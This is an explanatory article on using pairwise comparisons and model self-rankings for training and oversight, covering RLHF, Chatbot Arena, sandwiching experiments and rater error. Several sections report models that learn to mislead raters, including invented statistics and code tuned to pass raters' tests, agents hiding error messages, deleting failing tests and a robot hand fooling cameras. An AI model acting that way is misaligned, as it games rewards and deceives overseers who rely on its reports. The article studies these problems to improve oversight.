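# Overseeing AI when people cannot compare its outputs: model self-rankings and judgements that humans can check

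## How pairwise comparisons train and measure AI models

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs for the same task is better. For example, a person reads two answers to a request and picks the better one. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these choices to train models and to rank finished ones. Comparisons matter most for work that no program can mark. A program can check who won a game of chess or whether a sum is correct, but nobody has a formula for what makes a summary or advice good.

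In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed how to train on comparisons at scale, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of the software at work and chose the better clip in each pair, on average within five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the software learned to act in ways that the network scored highly. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Most people can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, even though it is hard to steer a robot's joints through one by hand or to write a rule for scoring it.

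### From a choice to a training signal

When applied to language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons, so that it can give any output a score that predicts human preferences. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. They need the reward model because reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and repeats what earned a reward, takes far more trials than people can judge. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the software's interactions, and the reward model supplied the rest of the feedback.

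*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, an early language model that often failed to do what users asked. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts (the requests that users type), and the model learned to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked several model outputs, and each ranking was split into pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers with no person involved, and training adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

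The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one output to the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the standard basis for a reward model. If output A has score r_A and output B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

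Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises A's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Fitting the reward model means looking for scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.16 if P was 85%, and 1.90 if P was 15%.

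The formula can also be rearranged to give the score difference from a win rate: r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, so InstructGPT's score is higher by ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, a lead of 0.90. These two results are enough to predict that GPT-3 with examples should lead plain GPT-3 by 1.73 − 0.90 = 0.83, and so win about 70% of the comparisons between them.

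Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A high score is therefore evidence that people would tend to pick an output over lower-scoring ones, but not that the output is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

The formula tolerates occasional random errors by raters, because these average out over many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Systematic errors, which recur in the same direction, do not average out. If raters regularly favour the more confident of two answers, the reward model learns to reward confidence.

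### Ranking whole models

The same formula can rank whole models if each model gets a score instead of each output. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, according to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Chatbot Arena*, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million. Because only the differences between scores matter, the site can fix one model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 points and score the others relative to it, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) explains. That paper also finds that removing a few votes can change the order at the top of the table.

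Developers and buyers treat such leaderboards as measures of capability, and the method has spread from chat to longer tasks. *DSArena* (2026) ranks models by users' choices between whole data-science analyses, and corrects for any tendency to favour the analysis in one position on the screen.

To test the quality of Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a sample of its match-ups again, checking facts with a search engine. Ordinary voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Most of the gap came from voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The prompts were everyday ones and the models dated from 2023, so the figures do not carry over to specialist work.

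The formula is only an approximation. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Similar models differ in only a few details, and voters who notice a difference tend to agree on which model is better. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters more to a company measuring by how much a new version beats the last one. The same problem may affect reward models, because the pairs of outputs used to train them often come from a single model and are therefore the most closely related of all, but Bakshi and colleagues propose this only as a hypothesis.

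A flaw in the votes puts a model in the wrong place on a leaderboard. The same flaw can also distort training, which pushes the language model toward whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because of the flaw. This leads to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task better. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons during training and found that this stopped the software from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

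Training and evaluation by pairwise comparison can also miss the same mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly by asking contractors which outputs they preferred, the same kind of judgement used to train it. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the result did not depend on a few individuals. But if contractors in general overlook a mistake, neither the training nor the evaluation will catch it. Detecting it requires ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on an output, established independently of the judge being tested. On several public tests of reading comprehension and translation that had ground truth, however, RLHF at first lowered performance, until OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training back in.

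### Why people compare when they could score

Choosing between two answers gives less information than scoring each out of ten, but it doesn't require raters to agree on what each score means. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for Arena because they saw no easy way to get a large crowd to grade by the same standard. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people in some tasks, and just as useful for training.

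Arena's votes have since shown that people's standards rose as AI improved, while their order of preference between models stayed steady. A vote of "both are bad" is an absolute judgement, and a vote for one answer is a relative one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses about 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher on the same pairs, so the rise was not just due to a change in who voted. Among votes that chose one answer, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

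That is good evidence that comparisons are steadier than absolute marks, but no evidence that they are correct, since a crowd can make the same wrong choice month after month. Unlike an absolute mark, a comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to use.

### The assumption that judging is easier than producing

RLHF can teach a model to do things its raters cannot do themselves, but only if the raters can recognise good work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The usual argument for this assumption is about search. Someone writing a proof has to find it among many failed attempts, while someone checking it only has to read that one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this from a case involving memory,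 in which people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it.

The assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one has known exceptions. Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" takes as much work as answering the question because the answer contains nothing to inspect. They argue that judging becomes easier again once the answer comes with an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to devise. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds a case from automated marking, in which a model may judge single answers well but still leave gaps when it has to list every acceptable answer in advance, a task that itself involves producing answers.

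The advantage is also less useful where no exact check exists. A judge with a reliable test can test candidates until one passes, and then knows that it is right. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that when a judge has only a rough sense of quality, picking the best candidate raises the expected quality but does not guarantee a correct answer.

Even if checking work is easier than producing it, checking can still be too hard for the person doing it. A research-level proof is easier to check than to find, for example, but most people can do neither. The assumption therefore supports human comparisons only while the person can check the work. Beyond that point, a comparison may carry little information about quality, and this limit matters more as models improve.

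### Supervising work that people cannot evaluate unaided

A judge is a person or model that evaluates outputs. When people can no longer judge reliably, one option is to have the model that produced the outputs judge them. A self-ranking is a model's ordering of its own outputs by quality. Experiments are needed to determine how accurate self-rankings are, and even when one is accurate, people still need some way to tell that it is.

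Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably evaluate unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term more narrowly, for goals that people can evaluate but that take too many resources to evaluate often. Its example was an office cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside lost phones. The staff could say what belongs to whom, but the robot cannot ask about every object. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis from resources to ability, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

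Human reviewers' time is still a constraint. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI-written code will overwhelm human reviewers long before the code exceeds what experts can understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

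Testing such a method is also difficult. Suppose a method for judging plans prefers plan A to plan B, and nobody can tell which is better. Researchers would see the same result whether the method was right or was persuasive but wrong. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes this difficulty part of the definition: the tasks that call for scalable oversight are the ones where people struggle to evaluate performance.

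Bowman and colleagues proposed to get around this with sandwiching, a design they credit to Ajeya Cotra. The researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants and less than experts. The participants use the oversight method to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts or access to anything they have written. When the participants are satisfied, the experts grade the result. For instance, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has learned from both good research and internet rumour, and clinicians would then grade the advice. The participants know less than the model, as everyone would with a more capable model, but here the experts can find their mistakes.

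Their own trial used the simplest method available, a conversation with a chatbot. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions at school, university and professional level. The other was QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without it. The trial used existing answer keys instead of live experts.

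| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, answers pooled by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together did better than either did alone, even though the model often made mistakes. Participants learned to trust it on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations they could look up in the story.

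The trial was small, and its conditions were in some ways favourable. Each task had five participants, and the researchers left out one from each group who had outscored the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which let them learn when to believe the model. People supervising work beyond human knowledge would not have those answers. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Pooled answers with the highest confidence on the scale, 99%, were wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% of the time on QuALITY.

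## When a human comparison stops carrying information

A human comparison carries information about quality only if the rater's chance of picking output A is different when A is better than when it is worse. If a rater picks A 70% of the time in both cases, the choice may reflect a preference for something else, such as length, but it gives no information about quality. It still goes into the training data, where it looks the same as an informative choice.

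### Why raters fail to see which output is better

Some raters have too little time to judge the answers. Most adults could tell which of two answers about a 5,000-word story is right if they had time to read it, but a few minutes is not enough. Bowman and colleagues' participants had five minutes per question and got fewer than half right on their own. Longer sessions solve this problem but cost more.

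Extra time does little to help a rater who lacks the necessary knowledge. Someone who reads no Estonian cannot rank two Estonian translations, even with a week to do it. Employers can usually hire someone with the right knowledge, but for some tasks no such person exists. For example, language models are better than people at guessing an author's gender from their writing.

A rater can also face too much material. A reviewer of a large program may understand every page and still miss that a change on one page breaks an assumption made hundreds of pages away. Splitting the work among many reviewers makes each share manageable, but then nobody is looking for faults in how the parts interact.

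Finally, the rater may never see the evidence that matters. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools. A person who reads only its final report cannot tell whether it deleted a failing test along the way. More time or expertise would not help, because the rater needs access to a record of the agent's steps. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, raters thought the hand was grasping a ball when it had only moved between the ball and the camera.

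Raters may split evenly because the two outputs are equally good, so an even split does not prove that any of these things has gone wrong. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, compared a Bradley-Terry ranking with the choices of human readers on 90 pairs of answers. The ranking agreed with the readers 68.9% of the time, about as often as two readers agreed with each other. The researchers expected no agreement beyond chance when two answers had the same underlying strength.

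### Random error and systematic error

Developers often deal with unreliable raters by asking several people and taking the majority view. If 25 people judge the same pair independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. With 101 people, it is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that a shared misconception makes each person right only 40% of the time. A majority vote of 25 people is then right about 15% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people about 2%. As in the first case, adding raters makes the verdict more stable, but here the stable verdict is wrong.

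An average can hide such a misconception. Suppose raters are right 65% of the time on four pairs out of five and 40% of the time on the fifth. Their average is still 60%, but a majority vote of 25 raters is right about 78% of the time, compared with 85% if they were right 60% of the time on every pair. As more raters are added, the majority's accuracy approaches 80%, because a very large crowd is almost always right on the four pairs and almost always wrong on the fifth.

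Random slips do much less harm. Let P be the probability that raters would choose A over B if they made no slips. Suppose that with probability e a rater records the opposite of the choice they meant to make. A vote for A can then come about in two ways: the rater prefers A and does not slip, or prefers B and slips. The probability of a recorded vote for A is

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e

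Subtracting one half from this gives (1 − 2e)(P − ½). As long as e is below one half, slips pull every win rate toward 50% but not past it. If P is 85%, a slip rate of 10% lowers the win rate to 78%, and a slip rate of 30% lowers it to 64%, so A still leads B. At a slip rate of 50% every pair looks even, and above 50% every order reverses.

Slips increase the number of comparisons needed to establish which output is better. For outputs of nearly equal quality, the number grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the slip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a slip rate of 10%, about 6 times at 30%, and 100 times at 45%. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to a slip rate of only 5% because a random answer is right half the time.

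This result requires e to be the same for every pair and in both directions, but raters' mistakes often depend on the content. If raters err mainly when the worse answer is the more confident one, e may exceed one half for those pairs. Their order would then be reversed, while other pairs would still be ordered correctly.

In information-theoretic terms, a rater who is right 40% of the time provides as much information as one who is right 60% of the time. On a question with two equally likely answers, each of their judgements provides about 0.03 bits, compared with 1 bit from a perfect judge. But people can use the 40% rater's judgements only if they know the rater is usually wrong and choose the opposite answer. Finding that out requires ground truth, which people lack when they fall back on comparisons.

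### How often experts agree

OpenAI's GDPval test removes two of the usual obstacles, lack of time and lack of knowledge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks ask for real work products such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by a professional.

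Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first grading of a task took an average of 109 minutes, while doing the task took 404 minutes. Judging was therefore easier than doing the work, as the usual argument for human feedback assumes, but only by a factor of about four. In wages, a review cost about $86 and the work itself $361.

Even under these conditions, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Graders could prefer the model's work, prefer the human's work or call a tie. Agreement counted as 100% if two graders gave the same verdict, 50% if only one called a tie and 0% if they chose opposite sides. On this scale, 71% and 66% are closer to chance than they first appear, because graders who picked a winner at random would reach 50%, and graders who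 picked at random among all three verdicts would reach 56%.

The agreement rate also does not establish how often the experts are right. Leaving ties aside, if each expert independently gives the correct verdict with probability a, two experts agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If this equals 71%, the experts are right either 82% or 18% of the time. The second figure is implausible for experienced professionals, but the agreement rate alone does not exclude it. If experts share misconceptions, their accuracy could also lie anywhere between the two figures.

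Some of these tasks probably have no single correct verdict. The graders considered structure, style, formatting and relevance as well as correctness. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. One expert may prefer a well-presented report with a small error and another a plain report without one, and neither has to be wrong. They disagree about what matters more to a client, and studying the two reports for longer would not settle that.

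Some of the disagreement was probably still error. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version, the experts rated the model's work as better 23% of the time. They rated it as bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". A pairwise comparison records all of these cases simply as losses. The grading was also less blind than intended, because some models had recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognises a model and has an opinion about it could make a systematic error.

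Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. As models improve, comparisons get closer and experts agree less, so the method gives the least information about the models developers most want to measure. The original study tested models from 2025. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes GDPval as closer to saturation than the two other tests of paid work it reviews. It also notes that the tasks are self-contained, whereas a real job often requires people to work out what the task is. A reviewer outside the test may therefore not have all the files.

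Agreement is lower still when the judgement is mostly a matter of taste. In *TASTE* (2026), panels of five designers compared AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, from typography to colour harmony. A randomly chosen designer agreed with the panel's majority 74% of the time. But that majority includes the designer's own vote, so the figure would be 69% even if all five voted by tossing coins. Panels split three to two on almost half of the pairs, and a model trained to predict the majority on those pairs would learn from labels that a single changed vote could reverse.

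Researchers often combine such votes into one label and treat it as ground truth. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice in software engineering, using ratings on a scale instead of pairwise choices. Six people had rated 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. All six gave the same rating for how well a message captured the change for only 8.5% of the messages. For nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

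He and colleagues also warn that a model can seem to judge better than people when the cases are ones on which people disagreed. On code summaries that divided human raters, GPT-4-turbo appeared to judge content better than the humans did. But when the researchers took one human rater out of the panel and treated that person as the judge, the person showed the same apparent advantage. Panel members will look inconsistent on cases selected for their disagreement, so any outsider will look good next to them. Before concluding that a model judges better than people on such cases, researchers need to make the same comparison with a person in the model's place.

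### Training on flawed comparisons

The damage that flawed comparisons do in training depends on how much the model can still improve at the task itself. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of real quality and persuasiveness, which vary independently and by equal amounts among a model's outputs. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 outputs then raises each by about 1.8 standard deviations, so half of the apparent improvement is real.

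The result is worse if the model has little room to improve at the task. If quality varies only a fifth as much as persuasiveness, picking the highest-scoring of 100 outputs raises persuasiveness by about 2.5 units and quality by about 0.1. Almost all of the rise in the score comes from persuasiveness, and raters who share the reward model's weakness will report a large improvement. RLHF adjusts the model instead of picking from a list, but it also favours whatever scores higher.

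Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories and articles, reduced here to two answers per question. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

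For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated earlier human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages, and the other learned from general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

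They then gave 35 people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers and editors, three minutes to judge each answer with the passage at hand. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The participants earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training. They judged outputs one at a time, so the study measured whether people could recognise correct work, which they would also need to do to compare outputs reliably.

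| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier verdicts on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on the programs. People approved of the trained models' work more often in all three set-ups, while the share of correct work barely changed. In the first set-up, people's judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

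Wen and colleagues also found that, before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant. After training, it argued consistently and supported its answer with invented statistics or selected quotations. Its programs had fewer separate functions and were harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test that its rater wrote, but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests and often failed the rater's first test. The students spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain why they missed errors.

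Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause of these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and concluded that major bugs in the training set-up may explain much of the effect. On QuALITY, the program cut the passages so short that in more than 85% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. A model cannot learn to be right more often when it lacks the text it needs, and a reward model that cannot see the passage can only reward arguments that sound right. This is the case described above in which quality has almost no room to improve.

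They then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, which used Chatbot Arena preferences. This time they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could take in long texts, and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the score no longer improved at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the score did not rise while accuracy fell, as it had originally. The effect therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

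Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. Many raters do lack the time, but this reason is less convincing for the shortened passages given to the model being trained, because a developer who wanted correct answers would let that model read the whole text.

The re-analysis does not undermine the human measurements. People accepted wrong work far more often after training than before. Even before training, they misjudged 31% to 43% of outputs, which shows how little a few minutes of checking can achieve on such tasks. Nobody has repeated the human part with corrected training, and the re-analysis examined the programming task only briefly, finding that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short. However, the experiments do not show that ordinary RLHF, competently run, produces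 this effect, let alone one of this size. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only whether these experiments show how strong that incentive is in practice.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives that incentive mathematically for raters who are perfectly competent but see only part of what the AI did. In one example, an agent installs software while a person reads its log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If an installation fails and the log contains no error, the person cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

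An example with made-up numbers shows how the feedback goes wrong. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. If the person thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of being a hidden failure and a 90% chance of being no attempt, it looks worth −0.6 to them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer the silent log to the log with the error 99% of the time. If they knew what had happened, they would prefer the hidden failure only 27% of the time. The person will favor the silent log as long as they think the chance that it hides a failure is below five in six.

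In the general theory, the person forms beliefs about what probably happened, given what they saw, and chooses the option with the higher expected value under those beliefs. Standard RLHF takes these choices as if the person had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons it therefore learns how good the agent's behaviour looks. Write J for the average true value of a way of behaving, and J_obs for its average value as it appears to the person. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the person overestimates what happened, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

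J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose one behaviour is truly best, another looks best, and neither is best on both counts. Moving from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side of the equation grows. The right side must grow too, so E⁺ rises, E⁻ falls, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, in which people overestimate the work more than they otherwise would, making it look better. The definition does not require intent on the AI's part. They call the second outcome overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value to make its good work visible. In their example, an agent produces a long, cluttered log that the user doesn't want while installing a package, because the user might otherwise assume that it had done nothing. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that training finds the best-looking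 behaviour. Real training may stop short of that, so the theorem shows the direction of the pressure but not its strength.

Lang and colleagues show that developers can correct for what the rater did not see only in some cases, even if they know exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log. Suppose that a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The rater's choices then reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward model could put a very high value on one and a very low value on the other and still fit every choice. More comparisons would not help, because they would all depend on the same average.

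In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck. The simulated rater's beliefs were known exactly, but nobody knows a real person's beliefs that well. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose to avoid the need for exact knowledge by using the internal workings of a language model to imitate what evaluators believe. They describe this idea as preliminary.

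### When outcomes can replace the comparison

Later events sometimes show which output was better, even though no one could tell at the time. How much this helps depends on how soon the outcome arrives and whether it measures what people care about.

A grandmaster may have no idea which of two chess moves is stronger if both were suggested by engines that play far better than any human, but can have engines play on from both positions many times and count the results. If one move wins 52% of games and the other 50%, a computer can play the roughly 5,000 games from each position needed to distinguish that difference from chance. This removes all four causes of failed comparison, because nobody has to understand either move. But the result depends on who plays on. A move that wins for an engine may lose for a person who cannot find the precise replies it requires.

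People can check a computer program by running it, but a test covers only certain inputs and somebody has to write it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems with tests, and three experts reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them. The audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower, but these faults alone affect about 16% of it. A test that replaces human comparison still depends on human judgement, because people design the test and can make the same kinds of mistakes.

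In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of long-standing open problems in a form that a proof checker can verify. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If two such proofs of the same theorem both pass, both are correct, and a mathematician's preference between them adds no information about correctness. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but this usually takes much less work than reading the proof.

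The checker does not measure whether a proof explains why the theorem is true. One proof may introduce an idea that solves ten other problems, while another checks thousands of cases. A mathematician has to understand both to compare them, so time, knowledge and volume are obstacles again. Which method other mathematicians later adopt is some evidence, but it takes years to emerge and also depends on fashion. Mathematicians may also disagree partly because their tastes differ, as designers do.

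Two long-term policy plans are even harder to compare. Suppose a government must choose between two plans to protect a coast from rising seas until 2100. Most of the results will arrive after the people who compared the plans have retired. The government will carry out only one plan, so nobody will see how the other would have done. Even a bad result may be due to an unlucky run of storms rather than a bad plan. Officials cannot repeat the test a thousand times from the same starting point, as the chess players can.

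Experts can still assess such plans against criteria set in advance. *EuroExec* (2026) did this for 413 difficult decisions of the kind that European executives face, using more than 4,000 hours of expert work, or about ten hours per question. Experts scored answers against a rubric and a checklist. By a generous standard, the best models solved about 50% of the questions and human experts solved more than 90%. On the rubric, a model judge gave the strongest model, Fable 5, 4.54 out of 5, while human evaluators gave it 4.14. But on the checklist, the model judge gave it 61.0% and the human evaluators gave it 61.9%.

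Those results measure whether an answer meets the standards that experts apply today. If the experts share a mistaken view of what makes a decision succeed, the rubric will contain it, and both the human evaluators and a model that follows the rubric will repeat it. Reviewers can still check a plan's arithmetic and sources now, and they can compare its forecasts for the next two years with what happens. A plan that fails these checks has a demonstrable fault. If both plans pass, the choice between them rests on expert opinion about the following decades, which no result can yet correct.

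## How accurately a model ranks its own outputs

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can write many outputs of varying quality for the same task. To get a self-ranking, developers give the same model the task and one or more of the outputs and ask it to score each one without an answer key. A program then sorts the outputs by score. To measure how accurate a self-ranking is, researchers use tasks with known answers and check the ranking against those answers.

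Accurate self-rankings would improve even the strongest models' results. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks for AI agents. If a perfect judge picked the best of five attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra's success rate would be 13.0 percentage points higher than with one attempt, and Claude Fable 5.1's would be 20.9 points higher. Developers can also use self-rankings as rewards in training, where ranking mistakes affect what the model learns.

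### Scoring one at a time, in pairs or in groups

The simplest method is to show the model one output at a time and ask it for a score, for instance from 1 to 10. But an 8 has no fixed meaning, a problem people also have when they give absolute marks. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that this is why models often give high scores to plausible but wrong solutions.

An alternative to scoring solutions one at a time is to show the model two at once and ask it to rate both. On coding and mathematics problems, the top-ranked solution was correct up to 10 percentage points more often with this method than with one-at-a-time scoring on the same scale.

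Buvanesh and colleagues extend this to small groups by putting four outputs in one prompt and getting a score for each. They illustrate the benefit with a competition problem about finding the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The equations have two solutions, with products of 576 and 1/576, so the answer is 1/576. Of 128 attempts by the open model GPT-OSS-20B, 45 gave that answer and 67 gave 576. The error came from assuming that all three numbers were greater than 1, when the problem only requires them to be positive.

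The researchers had the model score one of the wrong attempts 20 times with each method. Scored alone, the attempt got 10 out of 10 in 19 of the 20 trials. Scored in random groups of four, it got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of the 20. In one of those groups, another attempt had answered 1/576. The disagreement led the model to check whether numbers below 1 were allowed, and it found the mistake. The benefit of scoring in groups depends on which other attempts are included. When the other three are drawn at random, about 27% of groups contain no correct solution to compare with.

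Ranking more outputs at once does not always improve accuracy. On coding problems, the model made more systematic errors with groups of eight than with smaller groups, possibly because it had too much to compare at once.

### How repeated scores become an order

A model may score the same output differently each time, so developers usually repeat the scoring and average the results. To score outputs in random groups of four, a program shuffles 128 outputs, splits them into 32 groups and has the model score the outputs in each group, then reshuffles and repeats. Each round takes 32 calls to the model, while scoring outputs one at a time would take 128.

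Comparing every pair among 128 outputs would take 8,128 calls. Singh and colleagues use far fewer by running a Swiss tournament, as in chess, which pairs outputs with similar results so far. They also give clear wins more weight than narrow ones. Each comparison's weight is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, the largest possible difference, subject to a small minimum. If an output wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7, the win has a weight of 6/9 and the loss a weight of 1/9, so its score is 0.86, compared with a plain win rate of 0.5.

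In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) first arrange the outputs in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each output appears once in first position and once in second, so any preference for one position cancels out on average. They then compare the leading outputs with all the others. With two leaders, ranking 128 outputs takes 381 comparisons.

Whole-number scores often produce ties, which Kwok and colleagues found in 27% of comparisons on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. They avoid most ties by using the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose a model gives one output a 55% chance of an 8 and a 45% chance of a 9, and another a 55% chance of an 8 and a 45% chance of a 7. It would most likely report an 8 for both, but their expected scores are 8.45 and 7.55.

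### Ranking error and its two parts

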